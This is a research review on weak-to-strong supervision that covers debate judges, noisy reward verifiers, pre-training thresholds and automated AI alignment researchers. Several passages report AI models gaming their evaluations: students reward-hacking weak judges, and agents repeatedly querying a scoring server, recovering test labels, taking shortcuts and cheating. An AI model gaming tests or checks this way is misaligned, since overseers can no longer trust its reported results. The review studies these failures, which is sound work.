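Human judges bring their own knowledge and biases. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) asked people to assess answers from GPT-4 after telling them it was usually but not always right. In one study, 192 people talked with the model about questions on which it was 75% accurate, and half of them first read its arguments for both possible answers. Reading the arguments did not improve accuracy overall, although it helped when the model was wrong. In a second study, people researched the model's answers online and became more confident in them, even when the answers were wrong.

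Recchia and colleagues also reanalysed a 2022 experiment with more hopeful results, in which people working with a model had outperformed both the model and unaided people. On factual questions, participants who talked with the model for longer were less likely to be right. Participants may have answered the questions they knew and deferred to the model on the rest. If a model knows the answers to 75 questions out of 100 and a person knows 10 of the other 25, together they get 85 right without any skill at evaluating the model. If a later model knows 95 and the person knows 2 of the remaining 5, the gain shrinks from 10 questions to 2. Goel and colleagues described the same complementary knowledge in training, where it also shrinks as the strong model improves. Both studies used only GPT-4, so they don't measure the decline directly.

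In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) compared human and model judges on the same debates. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for opposing claims about little-known scientific and technological developments, such as supersonic airliners and mirror life. The researchers chose participants so that about half began with a mistaken belief about the topic. The table shows judges' accuracy before and after reading a debate.

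| Judge | Before | After | Statistically significant |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 41.3% | 57.6% | yes |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% | yes |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% | no |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% | no |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.9% | no |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% | no |
| Gemma 3 4B | 72.3% | 47.5% | yes |

People gained the most, but they also had the most room to improve, and they finished well below all the larger models. Carro and colleagues used prompts to give models mistaken beliefs in half of the cases, so that the models, like people, started near 50%. GPT-4o then rose by 7 points and Gemini 2.5 Pro by 10, while three other large models hardly changed. The contrast between people and models is therefore weaker than the title suggests.

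The evidence that debate beats consultancy for people is also weak. In consultancy, a single model argued for an assigned answer, which was wrong half the time, and people's accuracy fell from 51.3% to 48.8%. The percentages are consistent with groups of 92 people for debate and 80 for consultancy. With groups that small, the difference of about 9 points in final accuracy has a standard error of nearly 8 points.

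This experiment does vary the gap, because it changes the judge while keeping the debaters the same. Model judges tended to do worse when the gap was wider. Accuracy fell for all three small open models, although only Gemma's drop was statistically significant, and results for the larger models were mixed. Human judges didn't follow this pattern. Debate helped them, even though Carro and colleagues place them among the judges furthest behind the debaters. A non-expert and a 4-billion-parameter model can't be placed on a common scale, so the results can't give one curve for both.

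### Training a model against a weak judge

All of these experiments end when the judge gives a verdict. If verdicts are used as rewards in reinforcement learning, the strong model can learn which mistakes the judge overlooks and make more of them, which researchers call reward hacking. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) tested whether a critic could prevent this. They trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition-style mathematics, with the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as a fixed judge. They used the correct answers only to measure the results.

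The judge voted eight times on each solution. If six votes accepted it, the solver received a reward of 0.75 and the critic 0.25. The same model learned both the solver and critic roles. Its best accuracy was 74.7% with the critic, 72.6% with the judge alone and 77.3% with rewards based on correct answers. With the judge alone, accuracy declined after its peak while the reward kept rising. With the critic, accuracy held up for many more training steps. This matters more than the two-point gain in peak accuracy, because without correct answers a developer wouldn't know when to stop training.

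Kenton and colleagues report a performance gap recovered of 45%, but they measure it from the student trained with the judge alone:

(74.7 − 72.6) / (77.3 − 72.6) ≈ 0.45

If performance gap recovered (PGR) is measured from the judge's own score of 66.7%, as in the experiments with weak labels, it is about 76% with the critic and 56% without it. The published 45% uses a different baseline, so it is not comparable with OpenAI's figures.

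When the researchers used a weaker judge, the model learned to exploit it sooner. Letting the solver reply to the critic helped compensate for this. In early tests without a word limit, the critic wrote longer and longer objections and won almost every exchange, because the judge favoured length. Limits of up to 150 words prevented this, but they also cut short some explanations that might have helped the judge. Kenton and colleagues think that without such restrictions, debate training would probably end with the critic exploiting the judge.

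## 2026: Thresholds in the student's pre-training and in reinforcement learning

In most of the experiments so far, weak supervision gradually became less effective as the capability gap widened. Two lines of research from 2026 report more abrupt changes. One follows students through pre-training and finds that they can't beat their supervisor until they reach a certain stage. The other trains students by reinforcement learning from unreliable rewards. Some of these students tolerate a high error rate, while others stop improving or collapse.

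### Students at every stage of pre-training

During pre-training, developers save copies of a model, called checkpoints, at intervals. Yao and colleagues used them as students that differ in how much they have learned but not in size or design. They took 154 checkpoints of Pythia-6.9B and 317 of OLMo-7B, and a model from the same family with about 1 billion parameters supervised each checkpoint. The task was reward modelling, with one set of comparisons about helpfulness and another about harmlessness. For each set, the supervisor labelled 4,000 comparisons, and the student trained on them once.

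The earliest checkpoints, roughly the first 15 for Pythia, were no more accurate than their supervisor. Accuracy then rose above the supervisor's, flattened out and fluctuated. Both model families showed this pattern on both sets of comparisons.

A checkpoint from the start of pre-training has nearly 7 billion parameters but has learned almost nothing. Even with correct labels, it would probably score below its much smaller supervisor, so PGR has no meaning there. As pre-training continues, the student overtakes the supervisor, and its accuracy rises even as the gap widens. So the threshold depends on what the student knows, rather than on the gap becoming too wide for supervision to work.

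### The starting region

Yao and colleagues explain the pattern with a theorem about a much simpler model. As in Awano and Suzuki's theory, the correct answer depends on a single direction in a space with many dimensions. The student is also a direction, and it learns by turning towards the correct one. In 10,000 dimensions, a random direction is typically within about a degree of perpendicular to the correct one. The theorem assumes a hard task, with no linear or quadratic trend to guide the student. A student that starts from a random direction then learns almost nothing from a realistic number of examples, even if every label is correct.

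Pre-training gives the student a better start. The inputs vary more along one direction than along the others, and pre-training finds that direction. If it is close enough to the correct one, the student starts inside a region where training reliably pulls it the right way. The pull is at least μ times the student's distance from the correct direction, while the supervisor's bias pushes the student away with a strength of at most φ:

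net pull ≥ μ × distance − φ

Far from the correct direction, the pull wins. Closer in, it weakens until the bias can cancel it, at a distance of about φ/μ.

The theorem also requires the supervisor's bias, φ, to be no more than half the pull at the edge of the region. If μ is 1 and the region extends to a distance of 0.4, φ can be at most 0.2. Within this limit, the bound on the student's final squared distance rises smoothly with the bias, which contributes 2φ²/μ² to it. That contribution is 0.02 when φ is 0.1 and 0.08 when φ is 0.2. Above the limit, the theorem guarantees nothing, but it doesn't imply that the student will fail.

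The guaranteed region has a radius of only 0.6 to 6.1 degrees in the three examples that Yao and colleagues calculated, though their simulations suggest that the real region can extend to about 50 degrees. The theorem also guarantees only that the student stays inside the region. This means it beats any supervisor outside the region, but if the supervisor is inside too, the bound is too loose to show which is closer to the correct direction.

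### Is it a phase transition?

In physics, a phase transition is an abrupt change at a critical value, such as water freezing at 0°C. Yao and colleagues use the term for the point at which students begin to beat their supervisors, and their theory does contain something like it. With too little data, pre-training finds nothing of the special direction. At one strength of signal, the overlap between the direction it finds and the true one is

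overlap = √((α − 1) / (α + 1))

where α is the number of pre-training examples per dimension. Below α = 1, the overlap is 0.

| Examples per dimension | Overlap |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 1.5 | 0.45 |
| 2 | 0.58 |
| 3 | 0.71 |
| 10 | 0.90 |

The rise in overlap starts abruptly but is continuous. In another simulation, Yao and colleagues varied how well the special direction matched the task. As long as the signal was strong enough, the student's error fell smoothly as the match improved, from above the supervisor's error to below it.

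The language model results look more like this smooth fall than an abrupt change. Yao and colleagues write that performance "progressively improves" after the early checkpoints. Performance can rise steadily past the supervisor's level without a sudden jump, just as accuracy in easy-to-hard tests can decline steadily to below the untrained baseline. With a less accurate supervisor, the students would have crossed the threshold earlier.

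How abrupt the rise looks also depends on the horizontal axis. EleutherAI, which trained Pythia, saved 11 checkpoints in the first 512 steps of pre-training, then one every 1,000 steps up to 143,000. The first 15 checkpoints take up about a tenth of an axis that counts checkpoints but cover less than 3% of pre-training. A finished model is far past this threshold, at least for judging helpfulness and harmlessness. The threshold might come much later for mathematics or programming, which the study didn't test.

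The threshold also depends on the training settings. In one simulation, a student started with a larger error than its supervisor's. Its error stayed larger when the learning rate was very low, but fell below the supervisor's when the rate was moderate. At a high rate, every student's error jumped to that of a random direction, however small it had been at the start. This failure is sudden, but it is unrelated to the capability gap.

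The two best simulated students were better than their supervisor before seeing any weak labels. Their initial directions had correlations of 0.7 and 0.9 with the correct one, compared with 0.5 for the supervisor's. Only their later improvement can be attributed to the labels.

Yao and colleagues call pre-training essential for language models, but they acknowledge that students can beat their supervisors without it in some theoretical settings. Guo and colleagues' image classifiers also beat their supervisors without pre-training.

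### Predicting the threshold with linear probes

To find out what changes during pre-training, Yao and colleagues used correct labels to train linear probes on each checkpoint's internal activations. For the first 50 checkpoints, they compared the probes' accuracy with the students' accuracy after training on weak labels. R² is the share of the variation in student accuracy that probe accuracy accounts for.

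| Student and comparisons | R² for probe accuracy | R² for loss |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia, harmlessness | 0.90 | 0.26 |
| Pythia, helpfulness | 0.66 | 0.37 |
| OLMo, harmlessness | 0.56 | 0.35 |
| OLMo, helpfulness | 0.44 | 0.45 |

Probes predicted the students' accuracy better than evaluation loss did in three of the four cases. Part of this link may result from the experimental setup, because the students' answers came from a linear layer on top of a frozen model, so a student and a probe differed mainly in whether their labels were correct. Two quantities that both rise early in pre-training and then level off will also correlate even if neither affects the other.

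The result still fits the idea of elicitation. But the probe needs correct labels, so this test can't show directly whether a student is ready for work that nobody can check.

### Wrong labels and wrong rewards

If a weak supervisor labels a problem with a wrong answer, training pushes the student towards that answer even if the student would never have given it. In reinforcement learning, a wrong answer can earn a reward only if the student produces it, because rewards score answers the student has already given. If the answer key for a mathematics problem is wrong and the student never gives the key's answer, all its attempts score 0. GRPO learns from differences between the scores, so the student learns nothing from the problem, but it doesn't learn the wrong answer either.

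In reinforcement learning, a mistake in the reward that is rare at first can come to affect most of the student's answers. Each time the student is rewarded for a wrong answer, it becomes more likely to give that answer again and be rewarded again. Mistakes in weak labels don't spread this way, because the labels stay the same however the student behaves.

### Rewards that level off early

In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026) weakened the rewards in three ways. They gave the student very few problems, put wrong answers in the answer key, or removed the key and based the reward on the student's own outputs. The students were Qwen and Llama models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, trained with GRPO on mathematics, science or graph puzzles.

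The researchers tracked when each student's training reward saturated, which they defined as the first step at which it reached 99% of its highest value in the run. The table shows results for students trained on only eight problems. Gains are in percentage points, measured from the start of training to saturation. MATH-500 is a mathematics test, and SCP-Hard is a set of hard science problems.

| Student | Training problems | Saturation step | Gain on MATH-500 | Gain on SCP-Hard |
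|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | mathematics | 302 | 29.7 | 10.5 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | mathematics | 170 | 32.1 | 7.0 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | mathematics | 55 | 10.8 | 3.9 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | science | 268 | 25.3 | 14.5 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | science | 161 | 32.3 | 6.4 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | science | 61 | 7.3 | 1.8 |

Llama reached almost its highest reward within about 60 steps but improved the least on new problems. Rahman and colleagues conclude that it memorised the answers, and they recommend treating early saturation as a warning sign. Developers can check for it without any correct answers beyond those already used in the reward, although they can't be certain of a run's highest reward until the run ends.

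How late a model saturates is only a rough sign of how much it will gain. On MATH-500, the general Qwen model gained more than the mathematical one, which saturated much later. On one of two graph puzzles, a Llama model that saturated after 29 steps gained 10.1 points, compared with 8.3 for a Qwen model that took 150. The Qwen models were also base models, while the Llama models were already instruction-tuned, so Llama may have had less ability left to elicit.

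Llama saturated early even though its solutions to the mathematics problems were more varied than Qwen's. Another language model judged whether the reasoning in each solution was sound, meaning that it supported the final answer. Far fewer of Llama's correct answers had sound reasoning than Qwen's. On science problems, the students hardly differed in soundness. The variety of a student's sound solutions matched its later gains better than variety or soundness alone.

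### Wrong answer keys and self-generated rewards

Rahman and colleagues made the rewards noisy by replacing some correct answers in the answer key with the student's own most frequent wrong answer. This is harsher than inserting arbitrary wrong answers, because the student is sure to give the rewarded wrong answer sometimes. With 30% of the key wrong, most students did about as well as with a correct key. On mathematics and science, the Qwen models still improved with 70% wrong, while the Llama models did worse once 50% was wrong. Qwen also did worse from 50% on the graph puzzles, which were probably rare in its pre-training data. On mathematics, Llama's training reward was almost the same however much of the key was wrong, so it was learning the wrong answers as easily as the correct ones.

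Without an answer key, one method rewarded the answer that most of the student's attempts agreed on. Only the mathematical Qwen model improved with it. Qwen2.5-3B initially improved on science but collapsed after about 500 steps, as its attempts converged on a single output. Every student collapsed when rewarded for its own certainty. These collapses are the most abrupt failures in the study, but they happen over the course of training, and there is no capability gap to measure because there is no separate supervisor.

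### Training on reasoning beforehand

Rahman and colleagues then tested whether better preparation could improve Llama's poor results. They started from the base version of Llama-3.2-3B and gave one copy extra pre-training on about 52 billion tokens of mathematical text. They fine-tuned both copies on 43,500 mathematics problems, using either full reasoning or final solutions only. They then trained all of these students with reinforcement learning, using eight problems, an answer key that was 70% wrong, or majority-vote rewards.

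The copy that had both the extra pre-training and fine-tuning on full reasoning did best under all three kinds of weak reward. Its reward took longer to saturate, and its reasoning supported its answers more often. Without the extra pre-training, fine-tuning on full reasoning helped modestly with eight problems and with majority votes, but not with the faulty key. Fine-tuning on final solutions alone mostly failed, although it helped a little with the faulty key when combined with the extra pre-training.

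As with the Pythia and OLMo checkpoints, whether weak supervision worked depended on the student's preparation. This time the preparation included strong supervision, because the researchers kept only reasoning that led to correct answers. For work that nobody can check, such examples would have to come from easier problems.

### How much random error training tolerates

Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, studied errors that don't depend on what the student writes. Their main student, Qwen3 8B, learned to solve short programming problems. The verifier, the program or model that decides the reward, ran three tests on each solution. Each time a problem came up, the researchers made a new random draw and, with probability *p*, reversed the results for all the student's attempts at it, so that failing programs earned the reward meant for passing ones.

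A reversed group pushes the student in exactly the wrong direction. Apart from some technical corrections, the average push is therefore

average push = (1 − 2*p*) × push without errors

It is 80% of normal when *p* is 10%, 40% when *p* is 30%, and zero when *p* is 50%.

The push shrinks linearly as the error rate rises, but the student's score did not fall linearly. With correct rewards, the score averaged 89.0% late in training. The average stayed within a point of that with up to 20% errors, was 2 points lower at 30%, and dropped substantially at 40% and above. There were only 90 test problems, and at 20% errors the 95% interval for the change in score runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8.

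The length of training may explain this shape. Suppose a student needs the equivalent of 100 error-free steps and trains for 260, and each wrong step cancels a correct one. At 30% errors, it gets the equivalent of 104 steps, which is enough. At 40%, it gets only 52. The score then shows a threshold although the signal has none, and longer training would move that threshold.

Reversing the rewards for individual attempts did more damage than reversing them for whole groups. At an error rate of 10%, group reversals lowered Qwen3 8B's best score from 90.0% to 89.1%, while individual reversals lowered it to 86.4%. One likely reason is that when all eight attempts at a problem are correct, reversing the whole group leaves their rewards equal, so GRPO has no training signal. Reversing one reward marks a correct program as the only failure, and GRPO then trains the model strongly against producing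 it.

Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, review 58 studies of such errors. The general rule for random errors is that the push scales with

*J* = 1 − (share of wrong answers rewarded) − (share of correct answers rejected)

Students learn more slowly as *J* falls towards 0, learn nothing when it is 0 and get worse when it is negative. The table also includes results that Gupta and Joshi report from Lv and colleagues, who reversed the rewards for randomly chosen questions, and from Zhu and Kang, who built faulty answer keys from a model's own wrong answers.

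| Study | Student and task | Errors | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plesner and colleagues | Qwen3 8B, programming | random, whole groups | 2 points lost at 30%, much more from 40% |
| Lv and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B, mathematics | random, whole questions | 72.0% correct at 40% errors, compared with 75.9% without; no learning at 50% |
| Lv and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B, mathematics | random, whole questions | collapse at 30% |
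| Rahman and colleagues | Qwen, mathematics and science | student's own wrong answers | still improves at 70% |
| Rahman and colleagues | Llama, mathematics and science | student's own wrong answers | worse from 50% |
| Zhu and Kang | mathematics | a model's own wrong answers | 1.5 points lost at 10%, 9.8 at 100% |

There is no common breaking point. With random reversals, 50% is a natural limit because *J* is then 0, but Llama failed well below that rate. The limit does not apply in the same way to faulty keys, for which Zhu and Kang found a steady decline. Their keys were also less faulty than intended, since 16.4% of the supposedly wrong answers were correct.

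### Errors that the student can exploit

A weaker model's errors are seldom random. If it approves every program with a confident comment at the top, the student can learn to write the comment. Gupta and Joshi conclude that the kind of error matters more than the rate, and a small calculation shows why. Suppose a student's genuine attempts are right half the time, and the verifier scores them correctly. It also approves empty answers, which make up 1% of attempts at first. If each round of training multiplies each kind of attempt in proportion to its average reward, empty answers double relative to genuine ones:

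| Round | Empty answers | Average reward | True accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 50.5% | 49.5% |
| 4 | 14% | 57% | 43% |
| 7 | 56% | 78% | 22% |
| 10 | 91% | 96% | 4% |

An audit before training would have found the verifier wrong on only 1% of attempts. At round 4, the student still appears to perform well, but by round 10 almost none of that performance remains.

Real students have done much the same. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment by Egashira and colleagues in which the verifier wrongly accepted any answer containing the word "python", and accuracy fell from 85.6% to 0.6%. When the trigger was opening with the word "Certainly", accuracy stalled at 64.3%. A trigger that worked only half the time did not cause this harm, because it earned too little reward for the student to learn it. Li and colleagues used a language model as the judge, and 5 of 10 runs on mathematics collapsed,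 mostly into empty answers. Chance therefore helps determine whether a student finds the weakness.

This is the most plausible route to a sudden failure at wide capability gaps. A more capable student can produce more kinds of answers, so it may find a weakness that a less capable student never finds. But capability isn't the only factor, since Llama-3.1-8B resisted some exploits that Qwen models of similar size learned.

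### Changing the verifier or the student

Plesner and colleagues also varied the verifier's capability while keeping the student fixed. Instead of running the tests, they had a language model with 4 or 30 billion parameters predict whether Qwen3 8B's programs would pass them. The table shows the student's true score, which was 48.7% before training.

| Source of the reward | Best score | Final score |
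|---|---|---|
| Running the tests | 90.0% | 88.4% |
| 30B judge | 87.1% | 86.9% |
| 4B judge | 70.4% | 65.2% |

The student's final score was 1.5 points lower with the larger judge than with running the tests, and 23.2 points lower with the smaller judge. Training with the larger judge gave about 96% of the improvement over the untrained student that running the tests gave, and training with the smaller judge gave about 42%. With the smaller judge, the student's true score peaked early and then fell while the judge's rewards kept rising. Both judges accepted more than 90% of correct programs, but more of the smaller judge's approvals went to incorrect ones.

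This test directly compares how a stronger and a weaker judge affect the same student, but with only two judges and one run with each, it can't distinguish a steep slope from a threshold. The judges also differed in the kinds of errors they made, not just the number, so their size alone doesn't explain the result. The result is consistent with Kenton and colleagues' debate experiments, in which the student learned to exploit a weaker judge sooner. In another study that Gupta and Joshi cover, judges that were at most 81% accurate left the student worse than before training, while judges that were at least 92% accurate improved it. There may be a threshold between 81% and 92%, but it would apply only to that student and task.

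The gap can also widen when the student improves and the verifier stays the same. Gupta and Joshi cite measurements of a verifier that had no answer key. It rejected 68% of the wrong answers from a weaker model, but only 17% of those from a stronger one. Even if it had accepted every correct answer, *J* would have fallen from 0.68 to 0.17. These measurements come from fixed sets of answers, so they don't capture what a student might learn to exploit during training.

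## 2026: Automated researchers raise recovery at a fixed gap

Most of the experiments so far varied the models and kept the training method much the same. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (April 2026), Wen, Qiu and colleagues instead kept the same supervisor and student throughout and had AI agents search for better ways to train the student. PGR on the main task rose from 0.23 to 0.97. The agents were copies of Claude Opus 4.6, a language model from Anthropic, whose fellowship programme supported part of the work.

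### The model pair and the baseline

The supervisor was Qwen1.5-0.5B-Chat, and the student was Qwen3-4B-Base, which has eight times as many parameters and belongs to a later generation of the same family. Wen and colleagues chose this pair because the performance gap was substantial, the supervisor did better than chance, and each fine-tuning run took less than two hours. They did not measure recovery at other gap sizes.

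The agents worked on chat preferences, where a model has to pick the better of two responses to a user. OpenAI's reward modelling was the same kind of task, and students there usually recovered only about 10% of the gap. The test examples came from the two collections that supplied the training data and from two others. Wen and colleagues held back two further tasks, checking mathematical solutions and checking programs, to see whether the agents' methods would carry over.

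For a baseline, two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier papers. The first trained the student on all the weak labels, and the second used only the labels the supervisor was confident about. The third started from the student's own answers, and the fourth taught the student to write critiques that helped the supervisor judge. The best of the four reached a recovery of 0.23.

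### Nine agents and 800 hours

Each of the nine agents could propose a method, write the code, train models and send predictions for the test questions to a server, which returned a PGR. The agents had no direct access to the correct labels. They shared findings and code with each other. After five days, or 800 hours across all the agents, the best method had reached a PGR of 0.97. The search cost about $18,000.

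Wen and colleagues had given each agent its own vague starting direction, such as reweighting the training data. When they ran nine agents without these directions, the agents soon settled on a few similar ideas and made less progress. According to Anthropic's summary of the study, *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), these agents still reached almost three times the human baseline, which would put their recovery a little under 0.7.

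Wen and colleagues describe five of the agents' methods, but do not say which method reached 0.97.

| Method | What it does | PGR |
|---|---|---|
| Best of the four earlier methods | | 0.23 |
| Epiplexity | softens the labels of examples from which the student learns little | 0.62 |
| MDL curriculum | trains on the supervisor's most confident labels first, then on all of them | 0.68 |
| Overlap density | keeps the half of the examples whose weak labels best fit the student's internal representation | 0.75 |
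| EM posterior | estimates when the weak labels are wrong and corrects them | 0.78 |
| Probe with evolution strategy | uses a probe to weight the labels, then trains the student to be consistent | 0.93 |

If the accuracy gap were 20 points, the shortfall would be 15.4 points at a PGR of 0.23 and 0.6 points at 0.97.

The curriculum is simple given how well it scored. The student trains for two passes on the half of the data with the most confident weak labels, then for three passes on all the data at half the learning rate. The two researchers scored no more than 0.23 when they trained only on confident labels. Either the order of training matters a great deal, or part of the difference comes from how many variants the agents could run and score.

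### The probe and the consistency test

The method that reached 0.93 relies on the fact that the better of two responses is still better when their order is swapped. A model that picks whichever response comes first will give conflicting judgments for the two orders.

The method begins by fitting probes to the student's activations without any labels. Fitting finds a direction along which the two orderings of each pair get confident and opposite answers, and the method keeps the probe from the layer where this works best. This direction may separate better responses from worse ones, but it doesn't identify which side is better, so the method chooses the side that agrees with most of the weak labels.

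The probe then helps set how often the student trains on each example. If the probe and the weak label agree, the example's weight is the higher of their two confidences. If they disagree, at least one of them is wrong, and the weight is the lower confidence multiplied by a small number. For example, if the probe's confidence is 0.9, the supervisor's is 0.7 and the multiplier is 0.1, the weight is 0.9 when they agree and 0.07 when they don't, so the student would train on the first example about 13 times as often. The student makes one pass through this resampled data, with the supervisor's probabilities as its targets.

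The next stage of training uses no labels. The program makes small random changes to the student's trainable parameters, tries each change in both directions, and moves towards whichever scores better on 200 unlabelled examples. The score for each example is

(1 − |*p* − (1 − *q*)|) × |2*p* − 1|

where *p* is the probability that A is better when A comes first, and *q* is the probability that B is better when B comes first. A student that favours A at 90% in both orders has *p* = 0.9 and *q* = 0.1 and scores 0.8. A student that gives 90% to whichever response comes first scores only 0.16, and one that always answers 50% scores 0.

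This score doesn't measure whether the student is right. A student that always preferred the longer response could score very well. Rahman and colleagues' students collapsed when rewarded for their own certainty. The consistency requirement and the earlier pass over the weak labels may help prevent a collapse here.

Finally, the method trains 16 students from different random seeds and averages their answers after dropping the highest and lowest 15%. Averaging usually also improves models trained on correct labels. If the ceiling was measured with a single model, some of the 0.93 comes from averaging rather than better use of weak supervision.

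### Estimating when the weak labels are wrong

The method that reached 0.78 corrects the labels before the student trains on them. It first prompts the untrained student to choose between options A and B, using several wordings and both orders of the options, and converts the answers into a prior probability that A is better.

It then estimates how far to trust the supervisor on each question. The estimate depends on the supervisor's confidence, the strength of the student's own preference, how much that preference changes with the wording, and whether the two models agree. From these, it predicts how often the supervisor would choose A if A were better, and how often it would choose A if B were better. It does this without correct labels by finding the error rates that make the observed weak labels most probable.

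Bayes' rule combines the two sources:

odds that A is better = prior odds × P(weak label if A is better) / P(weak label if B is better)

Suppose the student's own answers give A a probability of 80%, but the weak label is B. The corrected probability depends on how reliable the supervisor is on similar questions. For simplicity, the table is for a supervisor that is equally reliable whichever response is better.

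| Supervisor's reliability | Corrected probability that A is better |
|---|---|
| 50% | 80% |
| 60% | 73% |
| 80% | 50% |
| 90% | 31% |

At 50%, the weak label adds no information, so the student's answer doesn't change. OpenAI's confidence loss also mixes the student's answer with the weak label, but in the same proportions for every question.

The student trains on the corrected probabilities. The method then uses the student's new predictions to re-estimate the supervisor's reliability and correct the labels again. It runs this cycle twice. The "EM" in its name stands for expectation-maximisation and refers to this alternation. At test time, the trained student answers alone.

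### How much the weak labels contribute

The descriptions show where the student's own prior answers and the weak labels are used, but Wen and colleagues do not report how much each contributes to either score.

| Method | From the student itself | From the weak labels |
|---|---|---|
| Probe with evolution strategy | the direction, and the later training for consistency | which side of the direction is "better", part of the weighting, and the targets for one pass of training |
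| EM posterior | the starting probability for every question | evidence for or against that probability |

The probe method might need little from its supervisor, because choosing the right side of the direction is a single yes-or-no decision that even a poor supervisor would usually get right. If the probe is right on 80% of examples and the supervisor on 55%, with independent errors, they agree on 53%. Over 10,000 examples, the sampling error is about half a percentage point, so the majority would almost certainly identify the right side. Recovery could then decline little as the supervisor weakens, but drop abruptly once the supervisor's accuracy is close to chance or its mistakes follow a pattern that the probe also detects. This is a guess, because the study used only one supervisor.

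The student's own answers were not enough in the baselines, where the method that started from them reached a PGR of at most 0.23. A direct test of how much the weak labels contribute would replace a growing share of them with random labels and measure how far PGR falls.

### Transfer to mathematics, code and Claude Sonnet 4

Wen and colleagues applied two of the methods to mathematics and code, adjusting the settings but not the methods. The best method reached 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on code, which Anthropic reports as double the human baseline. The second reached 0.75 on mathematics but worsened results on code.

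They attribute the failure to the second method relying heavily on the strong model's untrained answers, which are much weaker on code than on mathematics. The table of corrected probabilities shows how this can do harm. If the student wrongly gives A a probability of 80% and a supervisor with 60% reliability correctly chooses B, the method still gives A 73%, and the student then trains on it.

In a trial with Claude Sonnet 4, a much larger model, the best configuration gained 0.5 points on a test of judging which chat response is more helpful, a gain within the noise. Anthropic's summary and The Decoder's news report on the study, *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task*, both call the method in this trial the agents' most effective. But Wen and colleagues identify it as the EM posterior method, which scored 0.78 in the original experiment. On their account, the trial is little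 evidence against the methods that scored 0.93 and 0.97.

The researchers traced the disappointing result to the student's prior. On Anthropic's production data, the base model assigned nearly equal probabilities to the two responses, so the method had little information for correcting the weak labels. For example, if the student gives A a probability of only 52% and a supervisor with 60% reliability chooses B, the corrected probability for A is 42%. The weak label alone would give 40%, so the method is then almost the same as training on weak labels.

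Wen and colleagues suspect that they failed to elicit the model's preferences. They had asked it to choose between A and B without letting it reason first. They also acknowledge that the agents' ideas tend to depend on features of the particular data and models, so a method may fail where those features are missing.

### Shortcuts and repeated scoring

Some of the agents' high scores did not come from weak supervision. On mathematics, one agent found that the most common answer to each problem was usually correct, so it ignored the supervisor. On code, agents ran the programs to see whether they worked, or grouped the solutions by the model that wrote them and checked which groups were usually right. Testing on a second dataset did not expose these shortcuts, because the same patterns held there. Anthropic says the researchers detected and disqualified such entries. The main search used chat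 preferences because they offered fewer shortcuts.

Repeated scoring is more of a problem for the 0.97 result. The agents could submit predictions as often as they liked, so they could also use the test set to choose between methods. In an extreme case, an agent trained models with many random seeds, kept the one with the best score and used it to train the next generation. Agents also recovered some test labels by changing one answer at a time and checking whether PGR rose. Limiting submissions stopped this only when the limit was very strict, at around 10 over hundreds of hours.

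Luck can inflate the best score. If chance variation in PGR has a standard deviation of 0.05, the best of 100 equally good methods will score about 0.125 too high on average. This could turn a true PGR of 0.85 into 0.97, but it could not explain the whole rise from 0.23. The method also scored 0.94 on mathematics, although the agents had found it on a different task, so luck probably does not explain most of the gain.

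The same behavior appears in other automated research. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026) describes an agent running on the model GLM-5.2 that called a grader 128 times and kept the cut-offs that scored best on hidden test data.

### Follow-up studies

*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) used similar agents to reduce ten known faults in language models, including deception and flattery. This time the agents had to improve scores on three to five benchmarks at once, with another benchmark hidden from them. For all ten faults, the top method beat the untrained model on the hidden benchmark.

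The revised version, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), reports a test in which agents searched on only one benchmark, much as the April agents had searched on one task. The fault was prompt injection, in which a model obeys instructions hidden in text it is processing. The agents' best method closed 70.9% of the distance to a perfect score on the benchmark they could see, but it closed only 2.0% on one unseen benchmark and widened the distance by 11.9% on another. Three teams working on different single benchmarks for harmful requests also found methods with almost no average benefit on other benchmarks. The monitors caught cheating in 2.4% of 1,601 attempts, most of it re-running the same model in the hope of a higher score.

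In the August paper, a weaker model, Claude Sonnet 5, also wrote training data for a stronger one, an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. This brought the stronger model's score on an automated safety audit to 65%, compared with 72% for the released version. But the capability gap was tiny, 156 to 158 on a general index, and the audit scored every attempt, so Sonnet 5 did not have to rely on its own judgment.

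These follow-ups do not measure PGR again. *Inter-Agent Influence* (2026) uses the environment that Wen and colleagues released, but with stored scores, because it studies how agents persuade and deceive each other. It therefore doesn't replicate the April result either.

### What a falling curve may measure

The April study shows that PGR depends on the training method as well as the gap. With the same two models, it rose from 0.23 to 0.97. That rise is larger than the fall from 84% to 48% across Guo and colleagues' five pairs of image classifiers. The low recovery in OpenAI's reward modelling may likewise be due more to plain fine-tuning than to a limit on what weak labels can elicit, although the models and data were different.

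A curve that declines under one training method could therefore have two different causes. The invented PGRs below compare plain training with the best method found in a long search at each gap.

| Training | 10-point gap | 20-point gap | 40-point gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain training | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| After a search, case 1 | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.90 |
| After a search, case 2 | 0.95 | 0.70 | 0.25 |

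Wen and colleagues searched for better methods at only one capability gap, so their results fit two explanations of why recovery declines as the gap widens. Most of the decline may come from the weakness of plain training. Alternatively, better methods may help at narrow gaps but do little at the widest one, so the decline would persist.

To tell these cases apart, researchers would have to repeat the search at several gaps with the same effort at each, since uneven effort could create or hide a trend. At the April study's cost, six gaps would come to about $108,000. Each search would also need correct answers, because the agents used PGR to guide their search.

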